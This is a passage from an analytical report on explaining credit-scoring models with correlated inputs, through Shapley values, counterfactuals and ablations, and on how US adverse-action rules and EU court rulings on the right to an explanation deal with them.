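The unconstrained network sometimes gave people higher scores when they owed more in overdue payments. Equifax blames this on correlation between the inputs. In another case, SHAP's top reason for a low score was the share of an instalment loan still outstanding. The person owed 98 percent of the original amount, but paying it down would have lowered the score further.

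Correlation can certainly reverse an effect in this way. Consider the family of models

score = w × balance + (2 − w) × utilisation

where higher scores again mean higher risk. Setting w to 1 gives model A, and setting it to 2 gives model B. If w is 2.5, the model subtracts half a point for each unit of utilisation, so higher utilisation makes an applicant look safer. Yet its scores have a correlation of 0.994 with model B's, and it also gives 3 to the applicant at (1.5, 1.5). A network trained on a limited number of noisy records could easily end up with such a weight.

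A monotonic constraint requires w to be between 0 and 2, which rules out this model. But every value in that range gives the applicant the same score, so utilisation could account for all 3 of his points, none of them, or anything in between. The split depends on the training data and the details of training.

The explanations that Equifax calls illogical may be faithful to the network. If the network gives a higher score to someone with more overdue debt, an explanation that reflects this is accurate, and it is useful because it exposes a fault in the model. Equifax partly agrees, since it concludes that the problem lies in how the model is built.

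The unconstrained network's reasons differed from NeuroDecision's in content or order 99.79 percent of the time. This figure measures disagreement with the company's own product and counts a change of order alone as a difference, so it is not an error rate. In FinRegLab's study, two accurate models shared fewer than a third of their reasons, so almost any pair of models might differ this often.

The argument for the constraint doesn't depend on that figure, and the constraint seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. On 45,000 personal loan customers in Europe, Equifax's constrained network had a Gini coefficient (a measure of how well a model separates good and bad payers) of 0.421, compared with 0.424 for unconstrained XGBoost. FinRegLab provides some independent support. One of the companies submitted a monotonic version of XGBoost, and all six company models had AUCs between 0.844 and 0.871,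 close to those of the team's larger models.

### Explaining a network through a simpler model

Equifax also tested a popular shortcut, which is to score people with a neural network and take the reasons for their scores from a simpler model that imitates it. It compared a NeuroDecision network with a logistic regression that used the same 30 inputs. Among people the network scored at 400, the logistic regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The two models' reasons differed in content or order for 95 percent of consumers.

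For one consumer, the network's top reason was the number of debts in collection, while the simpler model's was bankcard utilisation. Utilisation was not among the network's top four reasons, so someone who acted on the simpler model's top reason might gain little.

For another consumer, all four reasons differed between the two models, but some overlapped heavily. The network's first reason was the number of times she had been 30 days late, and the simpler model's list included the number of accounts 30 days late and the number 60 days late. Equifax presents this case as a complete failure, but notices that listed only "late payments" would have matched on that point.

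The shortcut is risky mainly because one model can imitate another's scores without using the same inputs, as model B does with model A.

### Training the same model again

Small changes in training can also change the reasons. In the family of models above, raising w from 1 to 1.5 changes each score by half the difference between the person's balance and utilisation, typically about 0.2 points. But it cuts utilisation's contribution to the applicant's 3 points from 1.5 to 0.75.

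Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, tested how much retraining affects SHAP. They trained 100 XGBoost models on records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, using the same settings but different random seeds. The models performed almost identically, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781.

For each model, Lin and Wang added up the absolute SHAP values of each input over all the records and ranked the inputs by the total. They then measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W:

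W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of models and n is the number of inputs. S is the sum of the squared differences between each input's total rank across the models and the average of these totals. W is 1 if all the models rank the inputs identically and 0 if there is no agreement.

The consistency of the rankings depended on how important the inputs were, so a lender can't assume that one overall stability figure applies equally to every reason it might give.

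The researchers probably added to the overlap when they split each category field into separate yes-or-no inputs, one for each possible value, which turned 23 fields into 79 inputs. A person's repayment status for one month then occupies several inputs, and if one of them is "yes", the others must be "no". The trees can use these inputs in different combinations to make the same distinction, so a field's importance may be divided differently from one model to the next.

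The study used decision trees, so it does not measure how much a neural network's explanations would vary. Its rankings also describe the whole population, so two models could have identical rankings and still have different explanations for the same applicant.

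## Stated reasons for credit denials in the United States

A lender that retrains its model may start giving applicants different reasons for denying them credit, even if its decisions barely change. In the United States, the law requires lenders to state those reasons in a notice. Congress added the requirement to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and a federal rule, Regulation B, sets out what the notice must contain.

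### What the law requires

Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, a creditor generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it denies credit, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant they can ask for them. The same duty applies to certain unfavourable changes to existing accounts. The reasons must be the principal ones, and the creditor can't simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

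An official interpretation accompanies the regulation. Its main rules for scoring models are:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the creditor actually considered or scored.
- The creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without stating that it was too short.
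- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- There is no compulsory method for choosing them.

Shanklin and colleagues interpret the demand for accuracy as a legal requirement of faithfulness. They write that Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination by making creditors explain themselves, and to let applicants correct errors and learn where they fell short.

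The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score in the decision to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of their effect. If the number of recent inquiries is a key factor, the list can have five. The official interpretation of Regulation B doesn't accept these factors as a substitute for the reasons for the lender's decision, because they explain the credit score, which often comes from an outside company. If a lender's network uses both an outside credit score and utilisation as inputs, the same card debt can affect the decision through both, and the two lists may rank it differently.

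These rules exclude some explanations. Model B doubles the applicant's balance and does not use utilisation, but conditional Shapley values still attribute 1.35 of his 3 points to utilisation. A lender that named utilisation on that basis would be naming a factor it had not scored. A lender that takes its reasons from a simpler model that imitates the network runs the same risk.

A denial notice based on a counterfactual can break the rule against omissions. Under model A, which adds balance and utilisation, a lower balance alone would have reversed the denial. But a notice that named only the balance would leave out utilisation, which contributes just as much to the score.

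The rules give little guidance on which of the inputs a model uses are "principal", so the answer depends on the method the lender chooses.

### Changes to federal law

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to understand. It also warned that explanations computed after the fact are approximations, which lenders must be able to validate. In 2023, it told lenders not to pick the closest item from the regulation's sample list of reasons if that item did not accurately describe the real reason.

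The CFPB withdrew both documents on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. It withdrew dozens of others the same day. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, this did not change the Act or the official interpretation. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but they no longer have the bureau's guidance on how that duty applies to complex models.

In April 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its effects on a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

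The loss of the effects test matters when inputs are correlated, because a model can disadvantage a group through inputs that act as substitutes for a protected characteristic. A notice that lists one of those inputs can be accurate without revealing the pattern, since each applicant sees only their own reasons.

### Colorado's additional notice

Colorado has added its own requirements for automated decisions, including lending decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) became law in May 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaces a broader 2024 law that had not taken effect.

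The law applies when an automated system materially influences an important decision about a consumer. If the outcome is adverse, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the consumer how to find out which system and version it used, who developed it, and what kinds of personal data went into it. The consumer can correct inaccurate data and request a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correct data doesn't cover predictions or scores, so a consumer can dispute a wrong balance but not the model's estimate of their risk.

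The statute's required disclosures do not include the principal reasons for a decision, but it leaves the details to the state's attorney general. According to Byte Back (2026), the August draft of the attorney general's rules required specific principal reasons and did not accept a general reference to internal standards. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an October draft that also required disclosure of any score or inference used, the data behind it and any factor that led to automatic disqualification.

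Knowing the score and the data would help an applicant check for errors, but it would not show how the model used overlapping inputs. For example, models A, B and C all give the applicant at (1.5, 1.5) a score of 3.

Colorado adopted its rules on November 19, 2026. A summary by the National Law Review (2026) covers the 30-day disclosures, data correction and human review, but does not mention whether the requirement for principal reasons survived. A lender can use its federal notice to comply with the Colorado law if that notice also meets the state's requirements. At a hearing in October, commenters from the financial sector complained of duplicate or conflicting duties, as Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports. (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology.)

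The date when Colorado can start enforcing the law is also uncertain. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case, arguing among other things that the required disclosures were compelled speech. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) describes an agreement that a federal magistrate judge approved that month. Under the agreement, xAI would wait until the state had adopted rules under the 2024 law or a replacement, and would then have 28 days to seek an injunction. The attorney general would not enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request.

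The agreement predates the new statute, but the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) treats it as covering that statute too. The firm notes that xAI might not file a request at all. Even once enforcement becomes possible, the attorney general must, until 2030, give lenders 60 days' notice and a chance to fix a violation before bringing a case, according to the Colorado General Assembly's legislative summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

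### Points below maximum

Lenders had to choose reasons for denials long before they used neural networks. With the points-below-maximum method, a lender using a scorecard can cite the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the maximum. Equifax applied the same method to its neural networks.

The official interpretation gives two other methods as examples. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Lenders may also use any method that produces results substantially similar to those of either one.

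The three comparisons can disagree even on a scorecard that anyone can read. Take the Federal Reserve's deductions of 172 points for very high utilisation, 65 for a short average account age and 16 for several recent inquiries. Suppose that applicants who narrowly pass lose an average of 150, 20 and 10 points on these factors, and that all applicants lose an average of 60, 25 and 8. (These averages are invented.)

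| Comparison | Utilisation | Account age | Inquiries | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible points | 172 | 65 | 16 | Utilisation |
| Applicants who narrowly pass | 22 | 45 | 6 | Account age |
| All applicants | 112 | 40 | 8 | Utilisation |

People who narrowly pass also tend to have high utilisation, so it hardly distinguishes this applicant from them. The two official examples therefore give different first reasons. Lenders need only produce results similar to one of them, which gives them a lot of choice in which reasons they state.

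For a network, the method is an ablation with the safest value as the replacement, so it changes only one input at a time. Suppose that the safest value of both balance and utilisation is −2, or two standard deviations below average. For the applicant at (1.5, 1.5), replacing each input lowers the score by these amounts:

| Model | Balance | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| A: the sum of the two | 3.5 | 3.5 |
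| B: twice the balance | 7 | 0 |
| C: twice the larger | 0 | 0 |
| D: twice the smaller | 7 | 7 |

The method correctly ignores utilisation under model B but finds no reason for the denial under model C. If model C also added half a point for a recent delinquency, the notice would list only the delinquency, even though the applicant's card debt would be enough for a denial without it. The notice would then omit a principal reason, which the official interpretation forbids.

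The method also requires the network to score very unusual records. If utilisation falls to −2 while balance stays at 1.5, the two are 3.5 apart. With a correlation of 0.9, this is almost eight standard deviations from the typical difference, so a borrower is very unlikely to have such a record. The mean replacement used earlier put the two inputs only 1.5 apart.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed a more elaborate procedure in 2022. The bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues describe how it works:

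1. Group related inputs into factors that a notice could name. For example, several measures of past borrowing might form one factor called credit history.
2. Choose an approved reference record, and calculate the gap between its score and the applicant's, measured in log-odds of default.
3. Divide the gap among the factors with Shapley values, switching all the inputs in a factor together.
4. Name the factors with the largest values.

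This avoids two problems with the methods above. Under model C, with an average person as the reference, balance and utilisation each get 1.5 points instead of zero. Because the comparison uses the model's actual scores, an input the model never reads can't get any points by itself.

Grouping also keeps balance, limit and utilisation consistent, provided that the reference record is consistent too. Nair and colleagues' illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input. If a lender builds such a profile one field at a time, its utilisation may not match its balance and limit.

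How a lender groups inputs can change the ranking of reasons. The earlier applicant had Shapley values of 1.5 for balance, 1.5 for utilisation and 2 for delinquency. Delinquency ranks first if the lender treats these as three factors, but revolving debt ranks first, with 3, if the lender combines balance and utilisation into a single factor. A notice based on either grouping could be accurate about the shares it ranks.

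Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a group's value generally differs from the sum of the separate values from ordinary SHAP software, because switching the group as a whole allows fewer possible orders. They also warn that a large value for revolving credit doesn't show whether the reason is a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. The lender needs more evidence to turn the group into a specific reason.

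Nair and colleagues allow several kinds of reference record, including the point on the cutoff closest to the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cutoff. A notice explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who just met the standard. The first of the official examples uses this kind of comparison, which is more likely to show applicants where they fell short of approval. A highly favourable reference works more like points below maximum, and can emphasise differences that had little to do with missing the cutoff.

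### One applicant and two groups of narrow passes

Even a reference close to the cutoff leaves the lender with a choice, because people can narrowly pass with very different records. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, as described earlier, one applicant's leading reason changed from delinquency to revolving credit when the references changed from random narrow passes to similar ones. The full results show how different his two notices would be:

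| | Random narrow passes | Similar narrow passes |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilisation of references (his: 53%) | 53% | 27% |
| References with any delinquency | 54% | 100% |
| Average age of oldest account (his: 294 months) | 81 months | 181 months |
| Share due to delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Share due to revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Share due to age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

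A notice based on the random group would list delinquency first and the age of his credit file second. It would omit revolving credit, even if the lender had room for four reasons, because revolving credit's share is slightly negative. A notice based on the similar group would list revolving credit first and delinquency second.

The simulation's formula for default risk is public, so we can check which changes would have helped him. Reducing his utilisation from 53 percent to zero, with his limit unchanged, would lower his log-odds of default by 2.19, and removing the delinquency would lower them by about 2.57. Both exceed the gap of 1.76, so either change alone would very probably have got him approved. The fitted model differs slightly from the formula, but its typical error is too small to make approval unlikely. The notice based on random references would therefore omit utilisation, even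 though he could reduce it by paying off his cards, and doing so could have reversed the decision.

It would also give him a confusing second reason. His oldest account is more than 24 years old, yet the age of his file counts against him, because Sudjianto and Burakov built the simulation so that younger files have lower risk at high utilisation. The reason is true of the model, and the official interpretation requires lenders to disclose actual reasons even when their connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But a notice need not include the direction of an effect. If it listed only "length of credit history", he would almost certainly conclude that his history was too short.

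The similar reference group gave the more useful notice here, but it won't always do so. Everyone in that group has a delinquency, so his own delinquency explains less of the gap. If the delinquency were an error in his file, a notice based on that group that named only the first reason would give him no cause to check it, while one based on the random group would list the delinquency first.

His case is extreme, but revolving credit replaced delinquency as the leading factor in 11 percent of all the simulated denials, and the reverse happened in 5 percent. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula but keeping the same references changed the leading factor for only about 7 percent of applicants, compared with 32 percent when the references changed. In this simulation, the choice of references affected the reasons far more than model errors did.

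The model's typical error was also similar on the unrealistic records created by mixing two people's files (0.24 to 0.27 log-odds units) and on real denied applicants (0.23 to 0.30). This is reassuring for grouped Shapley values, but the model was trained on 100,000 records and was not a neural network, which might extrapolate less reliably.

Choosing randomly among applicants who narrowly passed is closer to the first official example, which refers to applicants at or slightly above the passing score but doesn't require them to be similar to the denied applicant. It is unclear whether a method that changes the leading factor for about a third of applicants is still "substantially similar." Sudjianto and Burakov treat the choice as a policy decision for the lender because no property of Shapley values determines which option is right.

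### When two factors act together

The procedure can leave out the most useful corrections even when the reference stays the same, as in an example from Shanklin and colleagues. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. A delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

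The Shapley calculation divides the joint effect equally, so short history and high utilisation get 2 each. A notice with two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting either the history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had received the wrong utilisation figure, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

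A notice with four reasons would include all four factors. But if the applicant had two more independent problems that added 2.2 and 2.1, those would take the last two places, and the notice would again omit both short history and high utilisation.

The obvious alternative is to rank factors by how much correcting each one alone would help. The gains here would be 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. They add up to 13.5, more than the whole gap of 9.5, because this method counts the joint effect twice. Nair and colleagues share the joint effect among the factors to avoid this double counting.

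Sharing also works better when either factor alone is enough to trigger the penalty:

| Factor | Shapley value | Gain from correcting it if the penalty needs both | Gain from correcting it if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If either of two factors is enough to cause a denial, correcting only one doesn't change the decision. A ranking by single corrections therefore gives both factors zero, as it did for balance and utilisation under model C. Shapley values give both a nonzero score, which at least keeps them on the list of reasons.

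However, the Shapley column is the same in both cases, so the applicant can't learn from it whether to correct one factor or both. The lender can find out by running the model with each factor corrected separately and then with both corrected. This takes only a few extra runs, and a notice could then state that the two factors counted against the applicant jointly.

The law does not settle which ranking is right. Shanklin and colleagues argue that Shapley values are a good basis for notices if "principal" means having the largest share of the gap, but Regulation B doesn't define it that way. A notice need not explain how each factor affected the decision, so it doesn't have to report shares. But notices are also meant to teach applicants and expose errors, and those purposes favour the corrections that would help most. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that lenders who divide joint effects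 among factors need to justify doing so, but they don't offer an alternative rule.

### What is known about compliance

Very little public evidence shows whether real notices are accurate. To check them, researchers would need a large sample of notices, the credit files behind them and the exact models that produced the decisions. No public dataset appears to contain all three, and no regulator publishes an estimate of how often lenders give the wrong reasons.

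Mortgage lenders have to report reasons for denial under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and much of that data is public. But the categories are broad, such as "credit history" or "debt-to-income ratio", so they can't show whether a lender correctly chose between two related inputs. The data also don't include the scoring model or the applicant's full credit file.

In January 2025, the CFPB published a special edition of its *Supervisory Highlights* on advanced technologies, which covered lenders' use of complex scoring models. Its examiners had found weaknesses in how lenders made sure that notices met the requirements, and directed the lenders to test their methods for selecting reasons. These findings show that the problem exists outside research papers, but not how common it is, because such reports do not name the lenders and this one gave no error rate for notices.

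In 2023, the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million after finding that employees had discriminated against credit card applicants they believed to be Armenian American and had given them false reasons for the denials. Those employees knew the real reason and hid it, which is the kind of conduct Congress wanted notices to discourage. A lender using a neural network could give a wrong reason without knowing it. The applicant couldn't detect the error either, because "high utilisation" looks plausible to someone with high utilisation, whether or not the model uses it.

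It is also hard to find out which methods lenders use. A patent application doesn't show that Wells Fargo chooses its reasons with Nair and colleagues' procedure. Shanklin and colleagues list several other tools for producing notices, but leave them out of their analysis because the tools' makers disclose less about how they work. FinRegLab's tests of commercial tools come closest to an independent audit, but they used research models and hypothetical denials instead of notices lenders had sent.

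An auditor would also need the version of the model that made the decision. Colorado's law requires lenders to keep compliance records for at least three years, and mentions version identifiers and change logs as examples. For an auditor to reproduce the reasons, a lender would also have to keep the input groups and reference records it used. In the case of Sudjianto and Burakov's applicant, an auditor could not tell from the model and the credit file alone which of the two notices the lender had sent.

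## The right to an explanation in the European Union

In the European Union, the duty to explain a credit decision comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers all kinds of personal data. The GDPR gives people several rights over automated decisions, but for years lawyers disagreed about whether these include a right to have an individual decision explained.

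### Two articles and a recital

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

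Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether a company makes such decisions about them. If it does, they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only recital 71, which is part of the preamble, does. The Oxford researchers Goodman and Flaxman thought the GDPR created a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2016 that it did not, because recitals are not binding and legislators had removed the right from the binding articles. Wachter and Mittelstadt later helped to propose counterfactual explanations.

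If they were correct, a lender could reply with just a general description of its system, such as "Higher balances and higher utilisation raise the score". That description is equally true of model A, which adds the two inputs, model C, which doubles the larger, and model D, which doubles the smaller.

### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union first had to decide who must provide the information. In the case behind CJEU (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

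The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that if only the lender's decision counted, nobody would have to explain the score. SCHUFA would owe no information about the logic of a decision it hadn't made, and the lender generally wouldn't have that information.

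As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks use the scores, in which a low score almost always leads to a refusal. The Court did not investigate this itself. Courts in other cases have to establish how the scores are used, and courts in Germany disagree about how to do so.

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a law blog's review two years after the judgment, finds that regional courts have generally taken a broad view. For the Leipzig court, an abstract risk that the score would be decisive was enough. In *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025), the Bamberg regional court (LG Bamberg) held that a score has a significant effect when it is an essential criterion for lenders, and awarded the claimant €1,000 in damages.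 SCHUFA intends to appeal these rulings.

Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich want specific proof that the score determined the refusal. They note that lending law also requires banks to consider income and assets. In the Nuremberg case, the lower court had dismissed the claim and accepted that the weights were trade secrets.

Whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score is also a question about reliance, and overlapping inputs complicate it in the same way. If a bad score and heavy debts were each enough for a refusal, a better score alone would not have changed the decision, even though the score did matter. An applicant who has never seen the bank's rules would struggle to prove that it mattered.

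### What the explanation has to contain

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of the dispute over the right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her uncreditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing.

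An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was inadequate. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling nevertheless decided that the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing new. She challenged that too, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included:

- the data it had used about her
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
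- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

In February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism behind an automated decision and its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, even if its system is complex. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people would not understand it.

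A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the interests in that case. Austria's rule generally excluding access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with EU law.

The words "actually applied" effectively require the explanation to be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet's account did not match the assessment that led to the refusal, the company had to explain the difference. But the judgment did not give the customer the list of other scores that the expert had recommended. An authority can check the explanation if a company claims secrecy and submits the details to it. If the company instead sends the applicant a plausible explanation without claiming secrecy, the applicant may have no reason to ask for a check.

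### Telling someone what would have changed the result

The Court also suggested that a national court "could" find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a variation in their data would have led to a different result. In *Explaining Explainability*, a white paper from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) interpret this as support for counterfactual explanations, which would help the person learn what to change.

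The judgment doesn't require an explanation to describe the smallest change in the data, or one that the person could make, and it leaves open whether related data should change too.

A what-if statement describes how the score responds when the data change, so it is a claim about functional dependence. This rules out some false reasons. For example, Model B doubles the balance and ignores utilisation, so changing utilisation alone could not alter the result, however closely the two are correlated. But the statement can still omit a great deal, depending on which variation the company chooses. The table shows what happens to the applicant at (1.5, 1.5), who scores 3 under every model and needs 2 or less.

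| Variation | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance lower by 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Utilisation lower by 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Both lower by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows together distinguish all four models. The last row is closest to what happens when someone pays down a card, but it is the same for every model. A company could follow the Court's suggestion by giving only that row, and the applicant would not learn whether the model uses his utilisation. If the company used model A, giving only the first row would hide the role of utilisation.

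If a national court required all three rows, the applicant would get useful advice and a fairly good idea of how the model scores him. With more inputs, the list would quickly become too long to be concise, so someone would have to choose which inputs to vary together.

### The score without each piece of data

A German court has already turned the Court's suggestion into a detailed order. The claimant in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and they refused her, mostly without giving reasons. The German court ordered the credit bureau, which PayTechLaw identifies as SCHUFA, to explain the scores it had sent in response to 19 enquiries.

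SCHUFA had to state, for each piece of data used, what the score would have been without it. If removing any one of several similar pieces of data did not change the score, SCHUFA had to state what the score would have been without all of them.

The explanation that the LG Bayreuth judges described is an ablation that removes inputs together when they can substitute for each other. The judges based it on the CJEU's sentence about varying the data, although changing a value and removing it are different operations. They thought this explanation would help people avoid behaviour that harms their scores, whereas a formula would be useless to most applicants and valuable to competitors.

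The order doesn't specify what should replace the missing data, and this choice can change the result when inputs are correlated. Under model A, the applicant would pass if SCHUFA replaced his balance with the average, but would still fail if it used balances typical of people with his utilisation. Either method could reasonably be described as scoring him without his balance.

The rule for similar data works well in the simplest case. Under model C, replacing either input with its average leaves the score at 3, so SCHUFA would have to remove both and report a score of 0. But a small change in the inputs can make the rule fail. If his utilisation were 1.4 instead of 1.5, removing his balance would lower the score to 2.8. Balance alone would then make a small difference, so read literally, the rule wouldn't require SCHUFA to remove both together. He would see scores of 2.8 and 3, neither low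 enough, and would not learn that the two inputs together account for his whole score.

It's also unclear what counts as similar. Two late payments probably count as similar, but balance and utilisation might not. A late payment and a high balance probably don't, even if both result from the same financial trouble.

The judges did not think these figures would let a competitor rebuild the system. With a readable scorecard, though, the change in score shows exactly how many points a value is worth relative to its replacement, and enough customers comparing their answers could reconstruct much of it. The judges also doubted this would matter much commercially, because SCHUFA's position depends more on the many businesses that supply it with data.

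The court awarded the claimant €3,000 for the sense of powerlessness caused by not knowing which data counted for or against her. It acknowledged that banks would probably have refused her even if SCHUFA had followed the rules.

### What people receive when they ask

The replies people receive are usually much less detailed. According to Blasek (2025), people who request their data from SCHUFA get general information, their scores and a rough description of the method, such as "logistic regression". They don't learn which information went into the calculation or how much weight each item had. In her example, someone receives a basic score of 99.62 percent and separate scores for banks, mail-order companies and shops, without an explanation of why they differ.

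An Austrian case shows that an applicant may learn little even after complaining. In October 2023, a man tried to switch to a new energy supplier through a service that arranges contracts. Within about a minute, he received a welcome email and then a refusal because of his credit rating. The supplier, which gets up to 10,000 applications a month, had automatically requested his score from the credit bureau KSV1870.

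He asked both companies for an explanation. The Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) found that the bureau had written that its scores could support other companies' decisions but had not mentioned an automated decision. The supplier mostly referred him to the bureau's information. After he threatened to sue over incorrect data, the bureau reviewed his score by hand and improved it. By the time the supplier offered him a different tariff, he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

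The Datenschutzbehörde applied the CJEU's reasoning and gave both companies four weeks to provide a proper explanation. They had to show which data and statistical principles produced the score, how important each input was and how it affected the result. The authority also banned the bureau from calculating scores about him for automated decisions without his consent.

An order to state the importance of each input seems to require an attribution, but it doesn't specify how to calculate one. As with US notices, the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values could determine whether the bureau names an input that its model never uses. The requirement to explain how each input affects the result favours marginal values.

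SCHUFA has responded to the pressure by making its scores easier to explain. Bauer and colleagues report that it uses only logistic regression and boosted decision trees, offers consumers simplified explanations in an app and gives full details only to data protection authorities. They suggest it does this partly to avoid having to disclose more sophisticated models in court. In 2025, SCHUFA announced a new score based on twelve criteria with published points, so people can add up their own score.

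A published table shows exactly how the score depends on each criterion, but not whether deductions for two related criteria reflect one reason or two, as the Federal Reserve's scorecard showed. A bank can also feed the new score into its own neural network together with income, debts and account data. The applicant would then understand the score but not how the network combined it with the other inputs.

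### New rules for consumer credit and AI

The Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, applies from November 20, 2026. Under Article 18(8), if a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and request a review.

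The directive covers any assessment that involves automated processing, so it avoids the dispute in the German courts over whether a score was decisive. However, the duty to explain falls on the lender, who may know the score but not how the bureau calculated it. The CJEU raised the same concern in the SCHUFA case. An applicant may need the lender to explain how it used the score and the bureau to explain how it calculated it.

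The text quoted by Bauer and colleagues also has a preamble that goes further than its article. The preamble calls for an explanation that includes "the main variables", but the article mentions only the logic and risks. If courts treat the main variables as part of the logic, they will have to decide which of several overlapping inputs are the main ones, a question that US law leaves open.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. This right applies even if a human makes the final decision, but only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. For consumer loans, the GDPR and the new directive will often provide it.

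The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. Most of the Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that the original date still applies to it. But the rule that defines high-risk systems is in the same chapter as the postponed duties. If that rule is postponed too, Article 86 will not cover any systems until December 2027.

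### Explanations from an interested party

Under all these rules, the company produces the explanation. Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this defeats the rules' purpose. Most people who demand an explanation are in conflict with the company, because it wants its decision to stand and they may want to overturn it. The usual methods can produce many different explanations of the same decision, so the company can choose one that makes it look harmless. The applicant will struggle to contest that explanation because it is defensible.

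Correlated inputs make this problem worse because they allow more defensible explanations, such as the equally short counterfactuals for model A. This ambiguity is less harmful when a developer is looking for faults in her own model, because she gains nothing from choosing a flattering explanation.

One reply is that the ambiguity comes mostly from vague questions. "How important was his balance?" has several answers, but "What would he have scored with an average balance and everything else unchanged?" has only one for any given model. A court can require an answer to the second kind of question, and the Bayreuth order nearly did. This reply is strong for a single question, but whoever decides which questions to ask still faces the same problem.

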